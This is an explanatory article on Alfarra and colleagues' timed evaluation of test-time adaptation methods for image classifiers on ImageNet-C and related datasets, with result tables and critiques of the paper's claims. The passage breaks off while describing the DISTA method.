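# Motasem Alfarra's evaluation of test-time adaptation under computational time constraints

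## What test-time adaptation does and what it costs

Test-time adaptation techniques change a trained machine-learning model while it is in use so that it can handle data unlike its training data. They must work without labels, which are the correct answers for the new data. Researchers mostly compare these techniques on image classifiers, usually by error rate, the percentage of images the adapted model misclassifies. The error rate doesn't measure how long adaptation takes. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, Alfarra, Ramazanova and colleagues (2023) proposed a test in which new images keep arriving while a method works, so a slow method adapts to fewer of them.

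### Distribution shift and ImageNet-C

An image classifier's published accuracy is normally measured on pictures similar to those it was trained on. Snow, a frosted lens or a failing sensor may change the pictures it receives in use. This difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

ImageNet-C is the standard testbed for test-time adaptation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 artificial corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include noise (such as the grain of a photo taken in low light), blur, weather effects, and digital damage such as pixelation. They represent problems that arise by chance, rather than changes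 an adversary has tuned to fool a particular network.

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet images. At the highest corruption severity in ImageNet-C, Alfarra and colleagues measured an average error rate of 82.0%. The rate ranged from 41.1% when only the brightness changed to 98.1% under impulse noise, which is close to the 99.9% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

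Some of those images may be impossible to recognize. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for a different purpose, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. Adaptation researchers still use that severity, and *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) runs all its corruption experiments at it. Much of the information clearly survives, since the best method in Alfarra's study reduces the average error to 52.0% when it has no time limit. Still, the 82.0% error comes from a harsh artificial test, and images from a camera in light rain would give a lower error.

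Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training networks on corrupted pictures, citing earlier experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not cope with other types. Nobody can list every shift in advance, so test-time adaptation learns from the shifted data itself. The model with no adaptation, called the source model, is the baseline for every method.

### Adapting during the forward pass

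In a forward pass, a network processes an image layer by layer, from the pixels to a probability for each class. It takes images in batches for efficiency, 64 at a time in most of Alfarra's experiments.

Between the layers of a ResNet-50 sit batch-normalisation steps, which hold the numbers flowing through the network in a steady range. For each channel (roughly, each feature that a layer detects) the step computes

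x′ = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. An unadapted network uses values of μ and σ stored from the training images. Fog or noise moves the real mean and spread, so the stored values no longer fit and every later layer receives distorted input.

The methods that need the least computation change only the normalization statistics. AdaBN, from 2017, discards the stored statistics and computes μ and σ from the incoming data. BN, from 2020, starts from the stored values and combines them with the new ones. Both run within the forward pass, which is needed anyway, so they add almost no computation. AdaBN alone lowers the average error on ImageNet-C from 82.0% to 68.5%. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that the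 estimates become unreliable when a batch has very few images, mixes several kinds of corruption, or contains mostly one class.

LAME also adds almost no computation, because it leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the output probabilities. The adjustment makes images with similar features more likely to get the same label.

### Learning from unlabelled predictions

The next group of methods changes the network's weights. These methods need a loss, which is a number to reduce, and backpropagation, which works backward through the network to compute how each weight should change to reduce the loss. This backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

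In ordinary training the loss measures how wrong the answers are. Without labels, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, minimise the entropy of the predictions instead:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and about 6.9 when it spreads it evenly over 1,000, so low entropy means the network is confident. TENT, a method by Wang and colleagues, assumes that confident predictions are more often correct. They found that this was true, and that heavier corruption raised entropy. TENT recomputes μ and σ as AdaBN does, predicts the batch, and then uses one backward pass to adjust γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The adjustment helps only from the next batch on.

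Entropy minimisation can fail because a network can also become confident by giving every image the same label. Niu and colleagues observed this collapse, and when they mixed all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, TENT cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%. Much of the work since TENT has been on keeping entropy minimisation stable.

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT. Its loss is low when each prediction is confident and the predictions together cover many classes, which rules out giving every image the same label. SHOT freezes the network's final classifier and trains the feature extractor in front of it, which has far more weights than TENT updates. It also averages the features of the images that the network currently assigns to each class, relabels every image with the class whose average is nearest, and trains towards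 those labels.

EATA is more selective about which images it learns from. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, noticed that images with very uncertain predictions led to unreliable weight updates. EATA drops every image whose entropy exceeds a threshold (0.4 × ln 1000, or about 2.8) and gives more weight to the remaining images with more confident predictions. It then drops images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, since they would add little new information. Both checks use only the output of the forward pass.

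On Gaussian noise, the entropy rule alone reduced the number of backward passes from 50,000 to 26,694 and the error rate from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the redundancy rule reduced them further, to 19,121 passes and 65.0% error. Running time fell by less, from TENT's 113 seconds to 102, because the standard software computes gradients for a whole batch even when the method needs only part of it, and working around this takes an extra forward pass. EATA's loss also penalizes changes to weights that are important for ordinary images, to keep the network from losing accuracy on its original task. Identifying those weights requires a small set of unlabelled, uncorrupted images beforehand.

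SAR (Niu et al., 2023) adds a defence against unstable updates. It looks for weights where entropy is low and stays low if the weights change slightly. It computes a gradient, shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises entropy most, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the weights from before the shift. If average entropy falls too close to zero, a sign of collapse, SAR restores the weights the model had before adaptation began.

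In Alfarra's measurements, SAR takes about eight times as long per batch as the source model, compared with three times for TENT and EATA. Alfarra and colleagues attribute this to a gradient-based filter, but the SAR paper describes a filter that uses an entropy threshold. The paper considers filtering images by gradient size but rejects the idea because gradient sizes vary too much between models and corruptions for a single threshold to work. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a later extension of SAR, repeats this explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists SAR among the methods that adopted the entropy threshold from EATA.

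SAR sends each image that passes its filter forward and backward through the network a second time. This second round seemed to add little time in the SAR paper's own timings, which were 115 seconds for SAR and 110 for TENT over 50,000 images, because only 12,710 images passed the filter. An implementation that runs both rounds on the full batch would take roughly twice as long as TENT. That may explain much of the gap that Alfarra's team found, though probably not all.

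### Augmented copies, feature clusters and diffusion

The remaining methods need much more computation per image. MEMO makes 64 altered copies of each image, adjusts the network to make its average prediction over the copies more confident, predicts, and resets the weights before the next image. This takes 65 forward and 64 backward passes per image. MEMO does not need a batch, so mixed corruptions and imbalanced classes do not affect it.

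CoTTA also relies on altered copies, but it keeps what it has learned as new images arrive. It labels the copies using a slowly changing average of past versions of the network, then trains the current version to match those labels. TTAC-NQ groups the features of the incoming images into clusters and pulls them towards the clusters that the training data formed, so it needs information from the training data.

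DDA modifies the input image rather than the classifier. It runs each corrupted image through a diffusion model, a generative network that builds pictures by removing noise step by step, to try to make the image resemble a training image. The unchanged classifier then predicts from the result.

Alfarra and colleagues timed each method against the source model on the same hardware:

| Method | What it changes | Where the time goes | Time per batch (source model = 1, rounded up) |
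|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBN, BN | Normalisation statistics | Forward pass only | 1 |
| LAME | Output probabilities | A small correction after the forward pass | 1 |
| TENT | Scales and shifts | One backward pass | 3 |
| EATA | Scales and shifts | Backward pass on selected images | 3 |
| SHOT | Feature extractor | Backward pass through more weights, plus relabelling | 3 |
| SAR | Scales and shifts | Two rounds of forward and backward passes | 8 |
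| TTAC-NQ | Network weights | Matching feature clusters | 12 |
| MEMO | All weights, then a reset | 64 altered copies of each image | 54 |
| CoTTA | Network weights | Predictions on many altered copies | 103 |
| DDA | The input image | Diffusion | 810 |

These ratios depend on the set-up. MEMO's ratio of 54 was measured on single images, which a graphics processor handles inefficiently even without adaptation, so it probably understates how much MEMO slows processing. In the timings that Niu and colleagues published with SAR, TENT processed 50,000 images in under two minutes, while MEMO needed more than 15 hours and DDA more than 40.

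### A test in which the data wait

None of this matters in the usual test. A batch arrives, the method adapts and predicts, and only when it has finished does the next batch appear. Alfarra and colleagues write the last step, the update of the weights θ from batch t to batch t + 1, in a form that covers all the methods above:

θ(t+1) = α · θ(t) + (1 − α) · θ̂(t)

Here θ̂ stands for the weights after adapting to the current batch. TENT keeps only these new weights (α = 0), DDA keeps the old ones (α = 1), and CoTTA mixes the two. The procedure does not account for time, so a method's score is the same however long it spends on each batch. DDA therefore ranks ahead of AdaBN, with an average error of 64.4% compared with 68.5%, although the source model could have handled hundreds of batches in the time DDA spends on one.

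The EATA and SAR papers report running times and numbers of passes, and a survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, measures computation, clock time and memory alongside accuracy. But separate running times don't show how much a delay affects accuracy. Alfarra and colleagues argue that on a live stream the delay itself changes the accuracy, because a busy method misses data it could have learned from. Their evaluation keeps the stream moving at a constant rate, so the error rate includes the effect of these delays.

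Alfarra and colleagues call the usual test "offline" or "current" and their own "online" or "realistic". "Untimed" and "timed" evaluation are less ambiguous names, since the survey by Wang and colleagues uses "offline" for methods that go through the whole test set repeatedly.

The work comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and Intel Labs. Alfarra was a doctoral student under Bernard Ghanem at KAUST, and did part of the work during an internship with Matthias Müller at Intel in Munich from August 2022 to January 2023. Ghanem and Müller are among the paper's nine authors. The preprint appeared in April 2023. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues presented the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024 under a new title, *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*.

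The paper's impact statement favours simpler and faster methods because they save computation, work in places with few resources, and do less harm to the environment. It does not argue from safety, although the introduction mentions changing weather and security breaches as sources of distribution shift.

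## Running the evaluation on a stream that does not wait

The timed evaluation simulates a live stream by feeding in stored, corrupted images batch by batch. It measures how long the method spends on each batch it handles and works out which batches would have arrived in the meantime. The method does not adapt to those batches, and a fallback model, a second copy of the network in its latest adapted state, makes the predictions for them.

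### From processing times to skipped batches

Alfarra and colleagues set the stream's rate, r, equal to the speed of the source model. If the source model takes 40 milliseconds per batch, r is 25 batches per second. They define the relative adaptation speed of a method g on a batch x as

C(g(x)) = ⌈r / R(g(x))⌉

where R(g(x)) is the speed at which the method processes that batch, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A method that takes 97 milliseconds per batch gets through about 10.3 batches per second. Dividing 25 by 10.3 gives 2.4, so C is 3. Despite the name, a higher value means a slower method. (The paper's appendix uses R for a processing time instead of a speed, which turns the fraction upside down but gives the same C.)

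The evaluation repeats four steps:

1. Take the next batch and time the source model on it.
2. Let the method adapt to the batch, predict it and update the weights, and time that as well.
3. Compute C from the two times.
4. Give the following C − 1 batches to the fallback model, then return to step 1.

The error rate counts every prediction, whichever model made it.

If C is constant and the batches are numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the method runs only when t is a multiple of C. It adapts to batch t, predicts it and updates the weights by the same formula as in the untimed evaluation. At every other t, the weights stay the same and the fallback model uses them to predict the batch. Setting C to 1 for every method reproduces the untimed evaluation.

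The table covers 12 batches. "A" marks a batch that the method adapts to and predicts. "F" marks a batch that the fallback model predicts, and the number after "F" is the last batch the method adapted to.

| Batch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| C = 3 | A | F0 | F0 | A | F3 | F3 | A | F6 | F6 | A | F9 | F9 |
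| C = 12 | A | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 | F0 |

### What the fallback model has learned

The quality of the F predictions depends on α, the share of the old weights that a method keeps after each update. TENT has α = 0, so its fallback model includes every adjustment through the last batch it handled. DDA has α = 1, so its fallback model is just the source model, and its work on one batch doesn't help with the next. CoTTA falls in between. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022), which introduced CoTTA, says the method also resets a small, randomly chosen part of the weights to their original values, a step the formula leaves out.

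The fallback model may also adapt somewhat without weight updates. A copy of TENT's network recomputes its normalisation statistics in each forward pass, so on skipped batches it still gets roughly the benefit of AdaBN. CoTTA's results suggest the same. CoTTA adapts to only about one batch in a hundred, yet its timed error of 68.0% is close to AdaBN's 68.5% and far below the source model's 82.0%.

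Taken literally, the rule also helps slow methods by letting the fallback model use the weights from batch 0 at batch 1, while the method is still computing them. In the example above, the fallback model predicts the batches that arrive at 40 and 80 milliseconds with weights that a real system wouldn't have until 97 milliseconds. This should matter little while one kind of corruption lasts, because the weights change little with each update. It could matter more for a very slow method when the corruption changes.

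The evaluation does not penalize late predictions either. TENT predicts each batch before its backward pass, so its predictions arrive almost as quickly as the source model's. MEMO and DDA do most of their computation before predicting, but their predictions count just as much even if they arrive seconds late.

### One batch in k, or one in k + 1

Alfarra and colleagues describe the skipping in two inconsistent ways. Under the formal rule, a method with C = k adapts to one batch in k. When describing the experiments, however, they write that the fallback model handles the next k batches after each adaptation. Read literally, this would mean that the method adapts to one batch in k + 1, which for TENT is a quarter of the stream instead of a third.

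Alfarra and colleagues almost certainly ran the formal rule. In discussing the results, they say that TENT adapts to a third of the batches and TTAC-NQ to one in twelve. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026), a later study of adaptation under time pressure, also describes the protocol as skipping k − 1 batches.

The published error rates can also be used to check what share of batches each method adapts to. Alfarra's team ran a variant in which random guesses, wrong 99.9% of the time, replace the fallback model's predictions. Suppose TENT's own predictions in that variant are wrong 61.6% of the time, its overall error in the main timed test. The total error should then be about 87.1% if TENT adapts to a third of the batches, or about 90.3% if it adapts to a quarter. The same calculation for EATA gives 85.1% for a third and 88.8% for a quarter. The published figures, 87.0% for TENT and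 85.3% for EATA, are both close to the estimates for a third.

### How much of the stream each method uses

Each ImageNet-C corruption has 50,000 images, which make 782 batches of up to 64. The published averages of C translate into roughly these numbers of adaptation steps:

| Method | Average C | Batches adapted to, out of 782 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBN | 1 | 782 |
| TENT, SHOT, EATA | 3 | 261 |
| SAR | 8 | 98 |
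| TTAC-NQ | 12 | 66 |
| MEMO | 54 | 926 of 50,000 single images |
| CoTTA | 103 | 8 |
| DDA | 810 | 1 |

DDA would still be working on its first batch when the last one arrived. CoTTA's computation time may depend on how damaged the images are. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), CoTTA averages predictions over several altered copies of an image only when the source model has low confidence in it. Low confidence is common at the highest severity, so CoTTA might have a lower C on less damaged images.

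The value for SAR looks too high for the experiments that produced the error rates. Applying the random-guess calculation to the other methods suggests that SHOT adapted to one batch in four, SAR to one in five and TTAC-NQ to one in ten. Separate timings are consistent with the estimates for SHOT and SAR. On an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card, Sreeram and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2.43 times for TENT, 3.03 for SHOT-IM (SHOT without its relabelling step) and 4.89 for SAR, which round up to 3, 4 and 5. SAR took almost exactly twice as long as TENT, as expected from an implementation that runs both of SAR's rounds on the full batch.

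One possible explanation is that Alfarra's team measured the published averages and the error rates on different hardware or in different runs. If SAR really had C = 8, it would have had fewer chances to learn than its published timed error reflects.

### Why the stream runs at the source model's speed

Tying the stream's speed to the source model's ensures that every arriving batch gets a prediction, because the fallback model does about the same work per batch as the source model and can always keep up. It also avoids having to choose a frame rate for a hypothetical application. A faster graphics card speeds up the stream along with the methods, which makes results from different machines easier to compare.

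Under Alfarra's rule, replacing ResNet-50 with a smaller and faster network also speeds up the stream, so a method gets no extra time from the change. Sreeram and colleagues object that a real camera delivers frames at its own rate, whatever network receives them.

The default speed is also demanding. On the card that Sreeram and colleagues used, it comes to about 1,600 images per second, enough for 53 video cameras at 30 frames per second. The source model would have no time to spare. Many systems run well below capacity, and Alfarra and colleagues cover these by multiplying the stream's rate by a factor η between 0 and 1:

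C = ⌈η · r / R(g(x))⌉

Alfarra and his colleagues test η at 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The method from the earlier example, which is 2.4 times slower than the source model, still has C = 2 at η = 1/2 but keeps up at 1/4. A method 8 times slower needs η to be 1/8 or lower. CoTTA, judging by its average, would still miss six batches out of seven at 1/16. As η approaches zero, every method has time to adapt to every batch, as in the untimed evaluation.

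### Timing each batch

Alfarra and colleagues recompute C at each adaptation step, rather than measuring it once at the start, because some methods do different amounts of work on different images and because processing times fluctuate with the state of the hardware. EATA, for example, may reject most of a batch. They also time the source model again at each step, so that a temporary slowdown affects both terms of the ratio.

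A program can move on before the graphics processor has finished its work, so timing the program without waiting for the processor may measure only how long it took to hand over the work. The evaluation therefore waits for all pending operations to finish before starting the timer and again before stopping it.

In practice C hardly changed during a run for SAR, SHOT, EATA or TENT, so repeated timing probably made little difference for them. Sreeram and colleagues point out that running the source model immediately before the method can prepare the hardware for the method's run, and that repeated timing adds measurement noise to a stream rate that is meant to be constant. They instead time the source model once in a long run beforehand, after a few warm-up batches, and keep that value. This seems better for a stream whose speed is supposed to be independent of the method.

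Alfarra and colleagues used batches of 64 images for every method except MEMO because the TENT and EATA papers recommend that size. They also tried sizes of 1, 16, 32 and 128. Nearly all the methods did much worse on very small batches, but the time limit still hurt most of them at every size. They averaged the main results over three random seeds, and in most experiments results varied very little between seeds.

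### The earlier test for continual learning

The idea of a stream that keeps moving came from related work at KAUST. Two months before the preprint, *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), by Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues including Alfarra and Ghanem, proposed a similar test for models that keep training on new data. In that setting the correct labels do arrive, but only after the model has predicted. A training method that is k times slower than the stream updates the model once every k steps and skips k − 1 batches of training data each time.

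Ghunaim and colleagues are stricter about when the new weights can be used. An older version of the model makes all the predictions until training on a batch has finished, and then the new version takes over.

They also measure computation in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) instead of time. Their reference method, experience replay, trains on each batch of 128 new images together with 128 stored ones, and they assume it just keeps pace with the stream. They divide every other method's number of training operations by that of experience replay. PoLRS, which trains three copies of the model, has a ratio of 3, so its updates arrive two steps late.

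Operation counts are the same on any machine, and one count is enough for a method whose work never varies, but they predict delay imperfectly. A count of necessary operations would be lower for EATA than for TENT because of the images EATA rejects. Yet Sreeram and colleagues found that ETA, which is EATA without the protection against forgetting, took slightly longer per batch than TENT. Measuring time, as Alfarra does, captures that difference, but the results then depend on the machine and on how well the code is written.

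Ghunaim and colleagues tested their protocol on 39 million dated photographs, where the task was to identify which of 712 places a photo came from. Experience replay beat every more elaborate method on the fast stream, reaching 20.3% accuracy, compared with 9.1% for GSS, which needed the most computation.

They then slowed the stream so that methods needing more computation could keep up, and gave experience replay extra training steps to match their computation. A method called RWalk beat ordinary experience replay on the slow stream, but lost to experience replay with the extra steps.

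In Alfarra's slower streams, where η is small, a fast method finishes early and sits idle until the next batch, while a slow one uses the whole interval. The comparison shows how much time each method needs, but it can't show whether TENT would catch up with SAR if it used the spare time for a second update.

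## Which methods do best when a second model covers the gaps

When the stream runs at the source model's speed and a fallback model predicts the batches a method misses, EATA has the lowest error rate, as it does in the untimed evaluation. The other methods rank quite differently in the two evaluations. Alfarra and colleagues published these results in 2024 and tested 15 methods that appeared between 2017 and 2023.

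The main experiment runs a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. It is episodic, meaning the model returns to its original weights before each of the 15 corruptions. The table gives average error rates in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Method | Untimed | Timed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 | +3.6 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 | −0.8 |
| TENT | 57.3 | 61.6 | +4.3 |
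| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 | +7.2 |
| TTAC-NQ | 59.0 | 66.5 | +7.5 |
| BN | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 | +6.5 |
| AdaBN | 68.5 | 68.5 | 0 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 | +5.6 |
| DDA | 64.4 | 82.0 | +17.6 |
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 | 0 |
| LAME | 82.7 | 82.7 | 0 |

EATA leads by a large margin. It adapts to only about a third of the batches in the timed test, but its error there is lower than any other method in the table achieves with unlimited time.

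DDA loses the most under the time limit. Without the limit, it has the lowest error of all the methods on the three kinds of noise, at 57.8% to 59.0%, compared with 62.4% to 65.5% for EATA. On the timed stream, the source model makes almost all of DDA's predictions, so that advantage disappears.

For the methods in between, the number of points lost is a slightly misleading measure. AdaBN reaches 68.5% error with almost no extra computation, so the gap between that figure and a slower method's error is roughly what the slower method gains by learning. When timed, EATA keeps 78% of that gap, TENT 62%, SAR 41%, TTAC-NQ 21% and CoTTA 7%, which matches the order of their C values. CoTTA loses fewer points than SAR only because its gap was smaller to begin with.

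### Is SHOT's lead about speed?

The abstract's one example of simple, fast methods overtaking elaborate ones is SHOT, from 2020, which outperforms SAR, from 2023. The table supports this, with error rates of 59.1% for SHOT and 63.4% for SAR, but speed explains only part of the difference. SHOT has the same C as TENT, so it should miss about as many batches. Skipping batches raises TENT's error by 4.3 points but lowers SHOT's by 0.8, which leaves SHOT 2.5 points ahead of TENT. If SHOT's error had risen as much as TENT's, it would have ended at 64.2%, behind SAR.

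AdaBN is an even weaker example of a faster method that becomes a better alternative. Alfarra and colleagues name it alongside SHOT, but with a fallback model it beats only MEMO, DDA and LAME, though it does much better without one. They also write that BN outperforms SAR by 1.7 points, but their table puts SAR 3.3 points ahead. The 2023 preprint has the same mistake and the same numbers.

Two smaller claims in the text don't match the table either. According to the text, SHOT gains 2 points on fog, but that gain is on frost, and SHOT gains 0.6 on fog. The claim that every reasonably efficient method improves on the source model for every corruption is also wrong for defocus blur, where AdaBN raises the error from 82.1% to 85.0%, and the timed versions of TTAC-NQ and CoTTA raise it to 86.6% and 87.4%.

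### Other images and other networks

Alfarra and colleagues repeated the episodic test on two more datasets. ImageNet-R contains artistic and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-3DCC applies corruptions that depend on scene depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. It also includes video-compression damage.

| Method | ImageNet-R, untimed | ImageNet-R, timed | ImageNet-3DCC, untimed | ImageNet-3DCC, timed |
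|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 55.7 | 57.1 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| TENT | 58.1 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| SAR | 57.5 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 71.4 |
| BN | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| AdaBN | 60.6 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| TTAC-NQ | 59.2 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 73.6 |
| CoTTA | 57.3 | 61.5 | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| SHOT | 70.3 | 62.6 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Source model | 63.8 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 73.9 |

The paper describes these results as consistent with those on ImageNet-C. EATA still comes first, and methods generally do worse under the time limit, but the headline comparison between SHOT and SAR does not hold. On ImageNet-R, SHOT has the highest timed error of any adapting method, 3 points above SAR's. Skipping batches also helps SHOT more on ImageNet-R than in the episodic tests on the other two datasets, because updating on every batch makes it worse than the unadapted model. SHOT's loss rewards predictions that cover many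 classes, which may work poorly on a dataset with only 200 of the original 1,000 classes.

On ImageNet-3DCC, BN beats SAR by 0.9 points. SAR's error under the time constraint is within 1.5 points of AdaBN's on all 12 corruptions, so its weight updates helped very little beyond recomputing the normalization statistics. CoTTA does worse than no adaptation.

The averages also hide that EATA, the best method in the study, does worse than the source model on both kinds of H.265 video compression in ImageNet-3DCC, with or without the time constraint. The source model's errors are 70.6% and 65.4%, while EATA's under the time constraint are 73.7% and 69.1%. A system that processes compressed video might do better without EATA.

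When Alfarra's team replaced ResNet-50 with the smaller ResNet-18, the methods kept the same order on ImageNet-C, with timed errors of 63.2% for EATA, 64.5% for SHOT, 68.3% for TENT and 69.5% for SAR. On a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, SAR has a lower error than TENT. Timing raises SAR's error from 43.8% to 54.5% and TENT's from 55.0% to 61.1%, compared with 70.1% for the source model.

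On the transformer, SAR finishes 6.6 points ahead of TENT, whereas on the ResNet-50 it finished 1.8 points behind. SAR is therefore the better choice of the two for a transformer, even at this stream speed. SAR, the more computationally intensive method, does lose more on the transformer, as Alfarra and colleagues stress. The larger losses may occur because transformers usually normalise each image separately, so the fallback model has no batch statistics to recompute and depends entirely on the weights learned so far.

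### Slower streams, larger steps, larger batches

The ranking on ImageNet-C also depends on how fast the images arrive. Alfarra and colleagues slowed the stream for EATA, SHOT, TENT, SAR and TTAC-NQ. EATA was best at every speed. When the stream ran at one eighth of the source model's speed or less, SAR came second and SHOT came last. TENT overtook SAR at one quarter, and SHOT rose to second at one half. TTAC-NQ, the slowest of the five methods, began to lose accuracy once the stream ran faster than one sixteenth of the source model's speed.

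On the graphics card mentioned earlier, one eighth of full speed is about 200 images per second, or the output of nearly seven video cameras. A system with that card and a single camera would be in the range where SAR beats SHOT. On a small processor in a robot or a phone, the source model may barely keep up with one camera, in which case the full-speed ranking is the relevant one.

TENT's score depends heavily on its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Alfarra's team tried four rates on Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation:

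| Learning rate | Untimed | Timed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| 0.0002 | 53.9 | 58.7 |
| 0.0003 | 52.8 | 57.0 |
| 0.0004 | 52.2 | 55.9 |

The time limit raises TENT's error by about four points at every learning rate, as the paper concludes. The table also weakens the case for ranking SHOT second. In the main experiment, SHOT's error under the time limit averages 55.2% on these four corruptions, and TENT's averages 57.6%. At the highest learning rate tested, TENT's error drops to 55.9%, which closes most of the gap, and it was still falling when the search stopped. Higher learning rates might increase the error on the other 11 corruptions, though.

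A real system would struggle to find the best rate because it has no labels to check the results against. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared nine methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* and concluded that such settings are exceedingly difficult to choose, because each batch affects how the model handles later ones. They also found that the benefit of adaptation varies greatly with the quality of the model being adapted, which fits the different results for the ResNets and the transformer.

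Batch size can change the winner too. With batches of 128 instead of 64, Alfarra and colleagues report that SHOT overtakes EATA.

### When the model never resets

An episodic test resets the model each time the corruption changes. In use, there may be nobody to detect the change and reset the model, so Alfarra's team also ran a continual evaluation, in which the 15 corruptions follow one another and the model keeps all its changes. They averaged the results over 11 orders of the corruptions, with three random seeds for each order. The last column repeats the timed episodic results for comparison.

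| Method | Continual, untimed | Continual, timed | Episodic, timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 56.4 | 57.7 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| TTAC-NQ | 81.8 | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| TENT | 84.6 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| CoTTA | 65.3 | 69.3 | 68.0 |
| SHOT | 88.4 | 78.2 | 59.1 |

The time limit now reduces the error of the methods that do worst. TENT's error without the limit is 84.6%, higher than the source model's 82.0%, but it falls to 65.6% when TENT misses two thirds of the batches. The standard deviation of its results also falls, from 16 points to 5. SHOT improves by 10 points but remains in last place, 17.8 points behind SAR. AdaBN carries over nothing it has learned from one batch to the next, so its error should stay at about 68.5% in any order, lower than that of both SHOT and CoTTA.

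Fewer updates can help because the losses favor confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. The first updates on a new corruption mostly correct distortions that all the images share. Later updates may increasingly reinforce the network's own mistakes, which carry over to the next corruption if the network isn't reset. Alfarra and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the early shifts, and skipping batches crudely limits it. In a single sequence that began with brightness changes and ended with clean photographs, the errors of SHOT, TENT and TTAC-NQ without time limits tended to rise as the stream went on, and such methods also did worse on the clean photographs.

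The time limit can also lower a method's error on a single corruption. On the vision transformer, TENT's untimed error on shot noise is 95.9%, worse than the source model's 93.3%, and the time limit lowers it to 88.9%. On a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image, SAR's error on fog falls from 94.3% untimed to 66.9% timed. SHOT may be especially prone to this because each of its updates changes far more weights than one of TENT's.

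EATA's and SAR's results barely change between the untimed and timed continual tests, and Alfarra's team credits their image filters. EATA also penalizes changes to important weights, but the penalty cannot explain much of this result, because ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, has the same averages, 56.4% untimed and 57.7% timed. The filter seems to be enough over 15 corruptions. *ReservoirTTA* (2025), which introduces a method for recurring conditions over long periods, derives bounds on how far such penalties curb collapse under a single kind of shift, and offers them as an explanation of EATA's stability.

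SAR and TTAC-NQ have lower timed errors in the continual test than in the episodic one. They complete so few updates on each corruption that resetting each time discards much of what they have learned. Resetting at every change of conditions may be the wrong policy for a slow method with some protection against collapse.

### RoTTA and correlated images

Consecutive frames from a camera tend to show the same things, whereas most of these tests shuffle the classes. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) introduced RoTTA for streams in which conditions change and images of the same class arrive together. RoTTA stores some incoming images in a memory bank, keeps the bank balanced across classes, and adapts to samples from it.

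Alfarra and colleagues tested RoTTA with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10-C, a set of small corrupted images in ten classes. RoTTA lowers the source model's error from 43.5% to 26.5% when the data stream pauses for it to adapt, but raises it to 49.0% when the stream keeps going.

If RoTTA's only problem were that it adapted too seldom, its timed error should have been between 26.5% and 43.5%. But it does worse than the source model on nine of the 15 corruptions. The increase in error is largest for altered brightness, where the source model has its lowest error. The source model misclassifies 9.3% of those images, and timed RoTTA misclassifies 35.3%. Alfarra's team argues that a slow method collects fewer images, so the memory bank is less varied and the model adapts to a poor sample of the stream. This seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause and covers only one method on one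 small dataset.

### Getting more from each batch

On a slow stream, a fast method could use its spare time to take several steps on the same batch. Alfarra, Correia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Adaptation with Source Based Auxiliary Tasks* by letting EATA take up to five steps per batch in the untimed episodic test on ImageNet-C. Its average error rose from 51.9% with one step to 54.0% with two, 59.8% with three and 70.3% with five. On images with reduced contrast, it rose from 54.6% to 97.3%. Extra time therefore helps EATA when the method uses it to adapt to new images, but taking more steps on the same images increases its error.

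Their alternative, DISTA, spends the second step on other data. It stores unlabelled, uncorrupted images like those the model was trained on, and for each incoming batch it does two things in turn:

1. It minimises entropy on the incoming images, with a filter like EATA's.
2. It takes a batch of clean images and trains the network to give the same predictions on them as the original, unadapted network does.

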